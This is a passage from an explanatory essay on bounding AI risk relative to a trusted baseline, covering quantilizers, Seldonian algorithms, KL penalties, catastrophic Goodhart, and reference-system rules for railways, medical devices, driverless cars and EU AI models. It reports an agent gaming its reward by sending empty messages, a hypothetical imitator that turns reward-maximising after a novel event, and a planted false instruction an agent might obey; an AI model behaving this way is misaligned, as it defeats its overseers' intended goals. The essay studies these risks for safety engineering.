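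Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The quantilizer drops the lower-scoring actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest by $1/q$, so $Q(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$ for every action. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

The agent's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. This bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function, so it covers harms that the agent's score leaves out.

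Suppose each of the base policy's actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per action. Over the plant's million actions a year, that allows up to 100 accidents, compared with 1 under the base policy. If the base policy is the human crew, which causes 0.08 accidents a year, then $1/q$ can't exceed 1.25 without breaking the limit of 0.1. The agent can then discard at most the lowest-scoring fifth of the crew's actions.

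The quantilizer reaches the full factor of $1/q$ only if all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring. This could happen if skipping a safety check saves time and the score rewards speed. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer is as safe as the crew.

No other agent can guarantee the same factor for every possible cost and get a higher expected score. The guarantee must hold even when the cost falls on a single action $a$, so that action's probability can be at most $\pi_0(a)/q$, and the quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as this allows. A simpler agent that draws $n$ actions from the base distribution and takes the best one has a similar guarantee. Its expected cost is at most $n$ times the base policy's, because it can only take an action it drew.

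*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell whether a particular apple is rotten. But the paper raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

### Benefits that the score leaves out

The guarantee requires a cost that is never negative, but people also do useful things that nobody thought to score. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, extended the guarantee to cover these. Suppose the unscored part of an action's value is never above $c$, and averages at least $-k$ for the crew. Then the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus

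$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

For example, suppose that 99 per cent of the crew's actions include a small unscored benefit worth 1 point, such as tightening a loose bolt, and 1 per cent do unscored damage worth 99 points. The benefits and damage cancel out on average, so $k$ is zero and the crew's record looks fine. If the damaging actions are also the highest-scoring ones, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes only those actions and loses 99 points every time. If unscored benefits have no upper limit, only plain imitation offers a guarantee, and quantilizing offers none.

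Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. In all three tasks, they beat agents trained to maximise that score. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball. The agents learned an approximation of human play from samples, so the experiments tested only a looser version of the theorem's setting.

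### Many actions in a row

The bound applies to one choice. An agent that quantilizes each of $n$ actions separately can make a particular sequence of actions up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{n}$$

times as likely as it was under the base policy. Suppose a vessel has three relief valves, and the crew shuts each one for inspection on 1 day in 100, independently of the others. The vessel bursts if all three are shut at once, which happens on one day in a million. If shutting a valve is the highest-scoring action because it completes an inspection, an agent with $q = 0.01$ shuts each valve every day. The vessel bursts on the first day, although the agent made no single action more than 100 times as likely.

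If the harms from separate actions add up, and no action makes later ones more dangerous, the total stays within the factor of $1/q$. Otherwise, the developer can have the agent quantilize whole plans. Treating the three valves as one decision, for example, limits the chance of a burst to 1 in 10,000 a day. But quantilizing a full year's work as one plan would remove nearly all the benefit. If the scores of the year's million actions vary independently, the best 1 per cent of years are only about 0.003 standard deviations per action better than average, compared with a gain of about 2.7 standard deviations per action from quantilizing each action separately.

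MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects more broadly that limiting how hard an agent optimises restricts its planning everywhere and reduces performance too much. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. It cites work by Farquhar and others in which an overseer's approval replaced later outcomes in the reward, which removed the incentive for hacks that take several steps to produce a reward. That could help with the valves, provided the overseer would notice a third valve closing.

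### Changing a policy only when the data support it

A developer can also leave the trusted policy in place until there is evidence that a new one is good enough. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh describe an algorithm for which the user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. The chance that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), generalised this to other constraints, such as limits on harm. They call algorithms with such guarantees Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. If $g(\pi)$ is the policy's harm minus the limit, the algorithm must satisfy

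$$P\big(g(\pi) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the method to language models. The developer splits the data in two, trains a candidate on one part and uses the other to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The bound is calculated on separate data because a candidate can look safe on its training data by luck. If a learned model scores how unsafe the behaviour is, the guarantee applies to those scores, which may differ from the actual harm.

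The developer can use records of the old policy as evidence about the new one by reweighting them. Suppose the crew uses a bypass pipe on 10 per cent of jobs and the new policy would use it on 40 per cent. Each recorded bypass job then gets a weight of 4, and every other job gets a weight of two-thirds. If leaks follow 1 per cent of bypass jobs and 0.1 per cent of the others, the crew's leak rate is 0.19 per cent and the estimate for the new policy is 0.46 per cent.

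This works well for leaks but poorly for rare accidents. If no record counts more than four times, the new policy's accident rate is at most four times the old one's. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the new policy's rate is below one in ten million requires the crew to take 120 million actions without an accident, which would be 120 years of work.

The error probability also accumulates over repeated updates. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. To keep it at 5 per cent over a year of weekly updates, the developer would have to set $\delta$ at about 0.1 per cent.

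Developers often set the minimum at the old policy's own performance, so the guarantee becomes "no worse than before". This doesn't establish that the old policy was safe enough. Total harm can also rise if the system is used more, and if a single score combines work with accidents, a new policy can cause more accidents and still pass by doing more work. If the guarantee allows each weekly update to be 2 per cent more harmful than the previous version, the agent can be 2.8 times as harmful after a year, so the developer should compare every update with the original policy.

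Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use similar evidence to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They cap the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each action, then rescale. Starting from a cap so low that the agent copies the safe policy, the method raises the cap in steps and stops before the estimated harm exceeds the user's limit $\alpha$. A quantilizer fixes its factor for the worst case, whereas this method can allow larger departures if the data show that they are safe. When loss can be at most $B$, the expected loss satisfies

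$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different.

The proof assumes that the safe policy already meets the limit. The method also treats the next, unseen case as having the worst possible outcome. With $n$ equally weighted records and $B = 1$, that adds $1/(n+1)$ to the estimate, so at the plant's limit even the safe policy needs about ten million accident-free records to pass the check. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 would then add 100,000 times the limit. The experiments used much looser limits. In a sequence-design task modelled on biology, over 80 per cent of an uncontrolled model's proposals soon became unusable, and limits above 60 per cent slightly improved the results. Prinster and colleagues also point out that their guarantee is an average over situations, so it gives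 little assurance about any particular one, and that it depends on the mix of situations staying stable.

### Penalties for moving away from a base model

Language-model developers commonly use a looser form of closeness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on a reward learned from people's judgments and subtract a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

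$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

which is measured in nats.

A quantilizer limits the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ for every action, while KL divergence averages its logarithm, so a KL limit can allow much larger increases in the probability of rare events. With $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer's KL divergence is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and it can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most 1 in 10,000. A policy restricted only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats can raise the same risk to 38 per cent. A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.00036 nats to guarantee a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, which leaves almost no room to improve on $\pi_0$.

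*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true utility plus an error and finds a further problem when errors can be extreme. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy.

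Suppose the error in the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ under the base model. A policy could copy the base model except on one action in 100,000, where it picks something with an error above a million. This raises its average reward by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.01 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, the same gain in reward would take about 10 nats, whatever error threshold the policy used. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, because the reward becomes very high while the policy is no more useful than the base model. At the plant, such a policy would take ten actions a year only because the reward overrated them.

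The theorem doesn't establish that training would find such a policy, and no such policy exists if the reward has an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards looked light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring text raised the reward by only a few hundredths of a point, with more than 13 nats of divergence. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

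*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Rényi divergence as the penalty, whose adjustable order determines how heavily large ratios count. As the order approaches 1, it becomes KL divergence, and as the order approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits.

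| Measure of closeness | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event, with a limit of 4.6 nats | Divergence of the policy that exploits the extreme error |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 38 per cent | 0.01 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1 per cent | 977 nats |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 1 in 10,000 | 988 nats |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, which used artificially heavy tails and attacks on the reward model, limits on higher-order Rényi divergence kept the measured reward closer to a better-quality reward than limits on KL divergence did. Their result answers Kwa and colleagues' objection, but keeping the gain in reward finite does not limit harm, which still depends on the base model's behavior.

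### When the base model only imitates the trusted person

The base model is usually a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can stay close to the imitation and still act in ways the imitated person never would. Suppose a crew member never opens a certain vent, but an imitator with limited data gives opening it a probability of 0.5 per cent. The imitator is a good model of the person, at a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes opens the vent and the person never does.

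The gap can be much larger in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues consider an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program acts like a person until some event happens for the first time, then maximises the agent's reward. Until the event, it fits the data as well as the program for the person. If the extra code takes 100 bits, the modified program has at least $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the original. An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour after the event while adding at most about 69 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator over its whole remaining life. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

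Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment, because real models are not idealised imitators. They trained an agent to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The base model was Mixtral, an open language model, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agent learned to send empty messages, because the student's replies were then often empty too, and an empty reply scored a safe 0.5. The first few empty messages used most of the budget, and after them the base model assigned a high probability to more. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real teaching conversations looks like this. In 89 per cent of comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversation better than the 20-nat agent's.

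The agent's silence in the experiment was not catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test whether maximising reward is simple, which the theorem also requires. The result does suggest that developers should limit divergence over a whole conversation and not only per word. Changing the measure of distance isn't enough to solve the problem, since even a cap on the ratio would let the agent multiply the imitator's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting KL divergence, because the agent would add probability only to the actions that maximise its reward, even if the base policy were perfectly safe.

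Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 2 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero, the imitator uses zero. These lowest values add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. With high probability the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, in which case an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person. Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several trained models, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

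### When the bound becomes absolute

With a cap of $1/q$ on the ratio, and harms that add up over actions, the agent meets the limit $L$ if

$$H(\pi_0) \le qL.$$

The developer therefore needs a stricter absolute claim about the base policy than about the agent, and it must be stricter still if the agent has more freedom to improve on that policy. At the plant, $q = 0.01$ requires a base policy that causes at most one accident in a billion actions. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion accident-free actions, or 3,000 years of the crew's work.

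The developer must also measure the policy that the agent stays close to. If that policy is an imitation of the crew, the crew's own accident record isn't enough, and the developer has to test the imitation.

The agent must also do the same tasks as the crew. Suppose the crew leaves the hardest 1 per cent of jobs to outside specialists, and would cause an accident on 1 in 10,000 of those jobs if it did them itself. An agent that copied the crew perfectly but took on all the jobs would cause about one extra accident a year, and no one could have predicted this from the crew's record.

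A base policy that can do very little is the easiest to use. The program that only tops up lubricant causes 0.02 accidents a year, a fifth of the 0.1 limit. Engineers could support that figure by analysing what the program can do, without having to count accidents. If a version of the program chose at random among permitted schedules, a quantilizer could pick from the best fifth of them and stay within the limit. It would also never open a valve, because it makes any action at most five times as likely as under the base policy, which never opens one.

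## Comparing the system with an accepted reference system

A developer who keeps an agent close to a trusted crew still has to measure how safe the crew is. Some regulators allow a shortcut by accepting a new system that is similar to a reference system and no more dangerous. Such rules exist for railways, medical devices and cars, and differ mainly in what the developer has to show about the reference system before the comparison counts as evidence.

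### Railways

France's GAMAB rule for railways (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. This is the relative claim $H(\pi) \le H(\pi_c)$, with the existing railway as the comparator and no allowance for a shortfall.

GAMAB compares only the overall level of risk, so one hazard can grow if another shrinks. Suppose the plant's crew causes 0.05 accidents a year from burst pipes and 0.03 from falls. An agent that caused 0.07 from burst pipes and none from falls would satisfy GAMAB, even though it caused 40 per cent more burst-pipe accidents. A rule against increasing any hazard could block a system that saves lives overall, which is a good reason to allow this. But the people who work near the pipes would face more risk.

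The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) works hazard by hazard instead. A company that wants to make a significant change to a railway can justify each hazard by following an established code of practice, by comparing the new system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The reference system has to meet four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
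- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It runs under similar operational conditions.
- It runs under similar environmental conditions.

The company can then treat the risks that the reference system covers as acceptable, and must adopt the matching safety requirements. Where the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, or add safety measures.

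The comparison doesn't cover hazards that the reference system never had. For those, the company needs a code of practice or an explicit estimate of the risk. The regulation defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that happens at most once in a billion operating hours, the same figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures. A company that cannot rely on a comparison may therefore have to meet an absolute limit.

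The plant's human crew would be a doubtful reference system for an AI agent doing the same job, because the agent has a different interface and acts on sensor readings and written instructions. For example, somebody could plant a false instruction in a maintenance log, and we could not estimate from the crew's accident record how often the agent would obey it.

The regulation also covers gradual change. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must count recent safety-related changes that it had judged too minor to assess. According to the preamble, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, the purpose is to judge whether these changes together call for the full process. An independent body then checks the assessment, but it can't tell the company which of the three methods to use, so the company can choose a comparison when an explicit estimate would look worse.

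### Medical devices

Requiring that a reference system would still qualify for approval rules out old systems that regulators tolerate only because they are already in use. US medical device law has no such requirement. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, which the FDA calls a predicate. This route is called 510(k), after its section number.

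The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or, if these differ, the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate can be a device from before 1976, which the FDA may never have assessed for safety, or a device that the FDA cleared by comparison with an earlier one. The US Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety".

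The best-known failure is the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold it in the United States without first running a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's predicates through 95 devices going back more than five decades. Surgeons had stopped using some of the early metal hips among them because they failed so often.

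DePuy's ASR hip joints shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. By the time DePuy recalled them in August 2010, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The registry for England and Wales showed that about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients had needed another operation within five years. Britain's advisory body on treatments had an absolute benchmark at the time that no more than 10 per cent of hips should need replacing within ten years, which the ASR XL exceeded in five.

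A chain of comparisons can fail even if every comparison in it is honest, because small permitted increases compound, as they can over an agent's weekly updates. If each device may carry a fraction $m$ more risk than its predicate, the risk after $n$ steps can reach

$$r_n = r_0(1+m)^n.$$

| Extra risk allowed at each step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.05 times | 1.10 times | 1.22 times |
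| 5 per cent | 1.28 times | 1.63 times | 2.65 times |
| 10 per cent | 1.61 times | 2.59 times | 6.73 times |

Ten successive increases of 10 per cent multiply the risk by 2.6. If the plant replaced its crew with an agent, and then replaced each agent with a new one on these terms, the accident rate could exceed the limit of 0.1 a year at the third replacement.

A regulator who allows no extra risk may still approve a slightly riskier product, because tests can't detect small increases. Suppose a new artificial hip is exactly as good as the old one, and 3 per cent of each need replacing within five years. To have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 10 per cent increase in that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the manufacturer would need to follow about 45,000 patients with each hip, enough to see about 1,400 failures of each. The comparison would need far fewer patients if the new hip were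 much better than the old one.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed the whole 510(k) route at the FDA's request in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*. It concluded that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't assess safety and effectiveness, and can't while the legal standard is equivalence to earlier devices that nobody had systematically assessed. The committee recommended replacing the route with one that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness throughout a device's life. It stressed that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. The FDA kept the route, which defenders value because it gets modest improvements to patients quickly.

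The FDA has since added absolute tests for some devices. In 2016 it required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to submit direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet performance criteria set by the FDA instead of testing their devices against a predicate.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A developer who only has to match an existing system has no duty to improve on it. British safety law imposes that duty through the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test, which the Ministry of Defence guidance also uses. The test's standard of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it.

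Suppose a safety measure costs $C$ a year and prevents an amount of harm $\Delta H$, and preventing one unit of harm is worth $v$. With $g$ for the disproportion factor, the operator must adopt the measure unless

$$C > g\,v\,\Delta H.$$

The law sets no value for $g$. Britain's nuclear inspectors, in evidence to the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public, with higher values for higher risks. Suppose an interlock would cut a maintenance agent's accident rate from 0.09 to 0.01 a year, and preventing an accident is worth £2 million. The interlock would prevent £160,000 of harm a year. With a factor of 3, the operator would have to install it unless it cost more than £480,000 a year.

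This rule is the closest of the engineering rules to near-optimality. If the operator has complied, every measure it rejected would have prevented less than $C/(gv)$ of harm, so no available measure would make the system much safer at a reasonable cost. The rule compares the system with a list of measures that somebody could carry out, whereas bounded optimality compares it with a program that probably nobody has written. A reviewer can check the list, add to it and ask for price quotes.

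Much depends on $\Delta H$, which is hard to estimate for an AI system. If two experts' estimates of how much harm a monitor would prevent differ by a factor of 100, so will their estimates of how much the developer should spend on it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces health and safety law in most British workplaces, avoids some of this difficulty by expecting operators to do at least what their industry already recognises as good practice. It uses cost calculations mainly to decide whether they should go further. Frontier AI developers have much less settled practice to start from.

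HSE also set limits on each person's yearly risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. Above the upper limit, HSE regards the activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. HSE's separate guideline for society as a whole is that an accident that kills 50 or more people should have a probability of less than 1 in 5,000 a year.

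Suppose 200 people work at the plant and each serious accident kills one of them. The agent that causes 5.2 accidents a year gives each worker a 2.6 per cent chance of dying in a year, which is 26 times the upper limit. Its developer may have done everything practicable, since even the best policy for its compute would cause 5 accidents a year. But without an upper limit, the least controllable technologies would be the easiest to defend. When a risk is harder to reduce, each reduction costs more, so the developer can sooner call the cost of the next one grossly disproportionate. A best-effort argument therefore counts only when the risk is already below the upper limit. The crew's 0.08 accidents a year put each worker's risk at 1 in 2,500, which is below the limit, so a best-effort argument could count for the crew.

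### Which human driver to compare with

The human driver is the obvious reference system for automated driving, but regulators disagree about which human driver to use. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers call this standard a positive risk balance. It compares the vehicle with all human driving, including driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

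Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard. Its safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer through their use. If bad driving accounted for 5 per cent of miles and 40 per cent of injury crashes, the remaining, careful driving would have a crash rate 37 per cent below the average. A vehicle that crashed 20 per cent less often than average would then have a positive risk balance, but it would crash 27 per cent more often than careful drivers.

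Most people would prefer the British standard if it were as easy to measure. Police records include crashes by drunk drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk, so researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. In September 2026, Waymo reported 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area (Waymo, 2026).

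| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 per cent |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 per cent |

The intervals here are calculated from the number of crashes and don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is still too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Waymo's cars would also meet the careful-driver standard for injury crashes unless careful drivers have fewer than about a fifth as many of these crashes as the average driver.

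The human figures come from police reports for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because human crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also raises the human rate to account for unreported injury crashes, which it assumes are 32 per cent of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's would be 74 per cent lower, which is still a large difference.

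The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared automated vehicles with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official narratives of automated vehicles' crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736 incidents in their sample. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

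The advantage varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, though Austin had few crashes. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures can both be correct because the studies count different crashes over different periods, and IIHS used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted them towards the districts it serves.

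The data have other limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that freeways, which IIHS had to leave out, account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is empty. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars probably explain little of the lower injury rate.

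Deaths are too rare to compare yet. By the $3/n$ rule, a company would need about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars have a lower death rate than the American average of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo needs more miles than that, because its cars have already been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo waiting in traffic.

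### What a better average can conceal

By late 2025, Austin's school district had reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In Texas, drivers in both directions must wait while children cross. Some of these cases happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, and federal agencies opened investigations.

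Nobody was hurt, so none of these incidents appears in the crash comparison. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and far more often in total, but the district pointed out that a driver who gets one ticket rarely gets another. Every car in Waymo's fleet can also have the same fault at once, whereas one driver's bad habit affects only one car. A hazard-by-hazard rule like the European railway regulation would have required the company to show that its cars were at least as safe around school buses as the drivers they replaced. An overall-safety rule like GAMAB would have let the company offset the fault with fewer crashes at junctions.

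In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and Waymo estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If that is right, the car reacted better than a person would have. But the comparison assumes that the human driver would have been going as fast as the car before braking, and a careful driver might have been going slower outside a school.

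Philip Koopman and William Widen argued in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a positive risk balance is not enough, because a company should not be able to make up for negligent driving, or for extra risk to vulnerable people, with fewer crashes elsewhere. Waymo's published data don't show a shift of risk to pedestrians, since injury crashes involving pedestrians are 93 per cent below the benchmark. The smallest reduction, 48 per cent, is in rear-end crashes, although IIHS found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front.

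Supporters of driverless cars complain of a double standard. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, said that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers can prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. For a vehicle with Waymo's record, this is a strong argument against a ban. It doesn't justify leaving a known fault unrepaired, since the company can fix the fault and keep the cars on the road.

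The net effect also depends on how much driving the service adds. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total mileage by over 80 per cent, which it considers unrealistic. But this assumes that its trips replace human driving. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train journey adds to the risk of a car crash. At the published rates, and counting only car crashes, injury crashes fall if at least 18 per cent of Waymo's miles replace miles that people would have driven. That is probably true today, but it is an assumption about how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which can't be confirmed from crash rates.

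Waymo says on its website that the crash data do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". To determine that, the company relies on a separate safety case, with acceptance criteria that each new software version must meet before release. The crash data combine miles from many versions, so they can't show that the next one is safe, but they do provide a later check on whether the company's process works.

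IIHS is more worried about the companies that don't publish their mileage, because outsiders can't calculate their crash rates without it. IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warned that the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### AI models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a reference-system rule in its safety and security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" on a particular systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, so a model might qualify for one risk and not another.

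The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the Code presumes this knowledge for the developer's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

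The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, in their safeguards for example, is likely to increase the risk materially.

The developer may ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, but has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information.

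The benchmark condition treats lower ability as a sign of lower risk. It suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model and rules out most models that advance the frontier. But a weaker model can be more dangerous if it has worse safeguards, new tools or many more users, so the other two conditions matter as much. The Code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk, so a developer who released a similar model to a hundred times as many people would have to consider whether the claim still held.

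A model that qualifies gets four exemptions.

| Usual duty | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | Not required for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for the risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to manage the risk | Not required for the model's report, or for the framework if all the developer's models qualify |

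The rule mainly removes outside scrutiny. The developer still has to run its own evaluations, decide by its own criteria whether the risks are acceptable, apply safeguards, report serious incidents, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

In some respects the Code is stricter than the 510(k) route. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. A serious incident involving a reference model can also require a new report on the models the developer compared with it. But a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, much as a device from before 1976 can serve as a predicate.

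The Code doesn't state whether a model that used the exemptions can become the reference for the next one. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment, and elsewhere the Code describes the exemptions as omitted parts of that assessment. On that reading, a model that used them can't become a reference, and developers must compare every new model with one that went through the whole process. The AI Office could confirm this reading to prevent the gradual drift that the hip implants illustrate.

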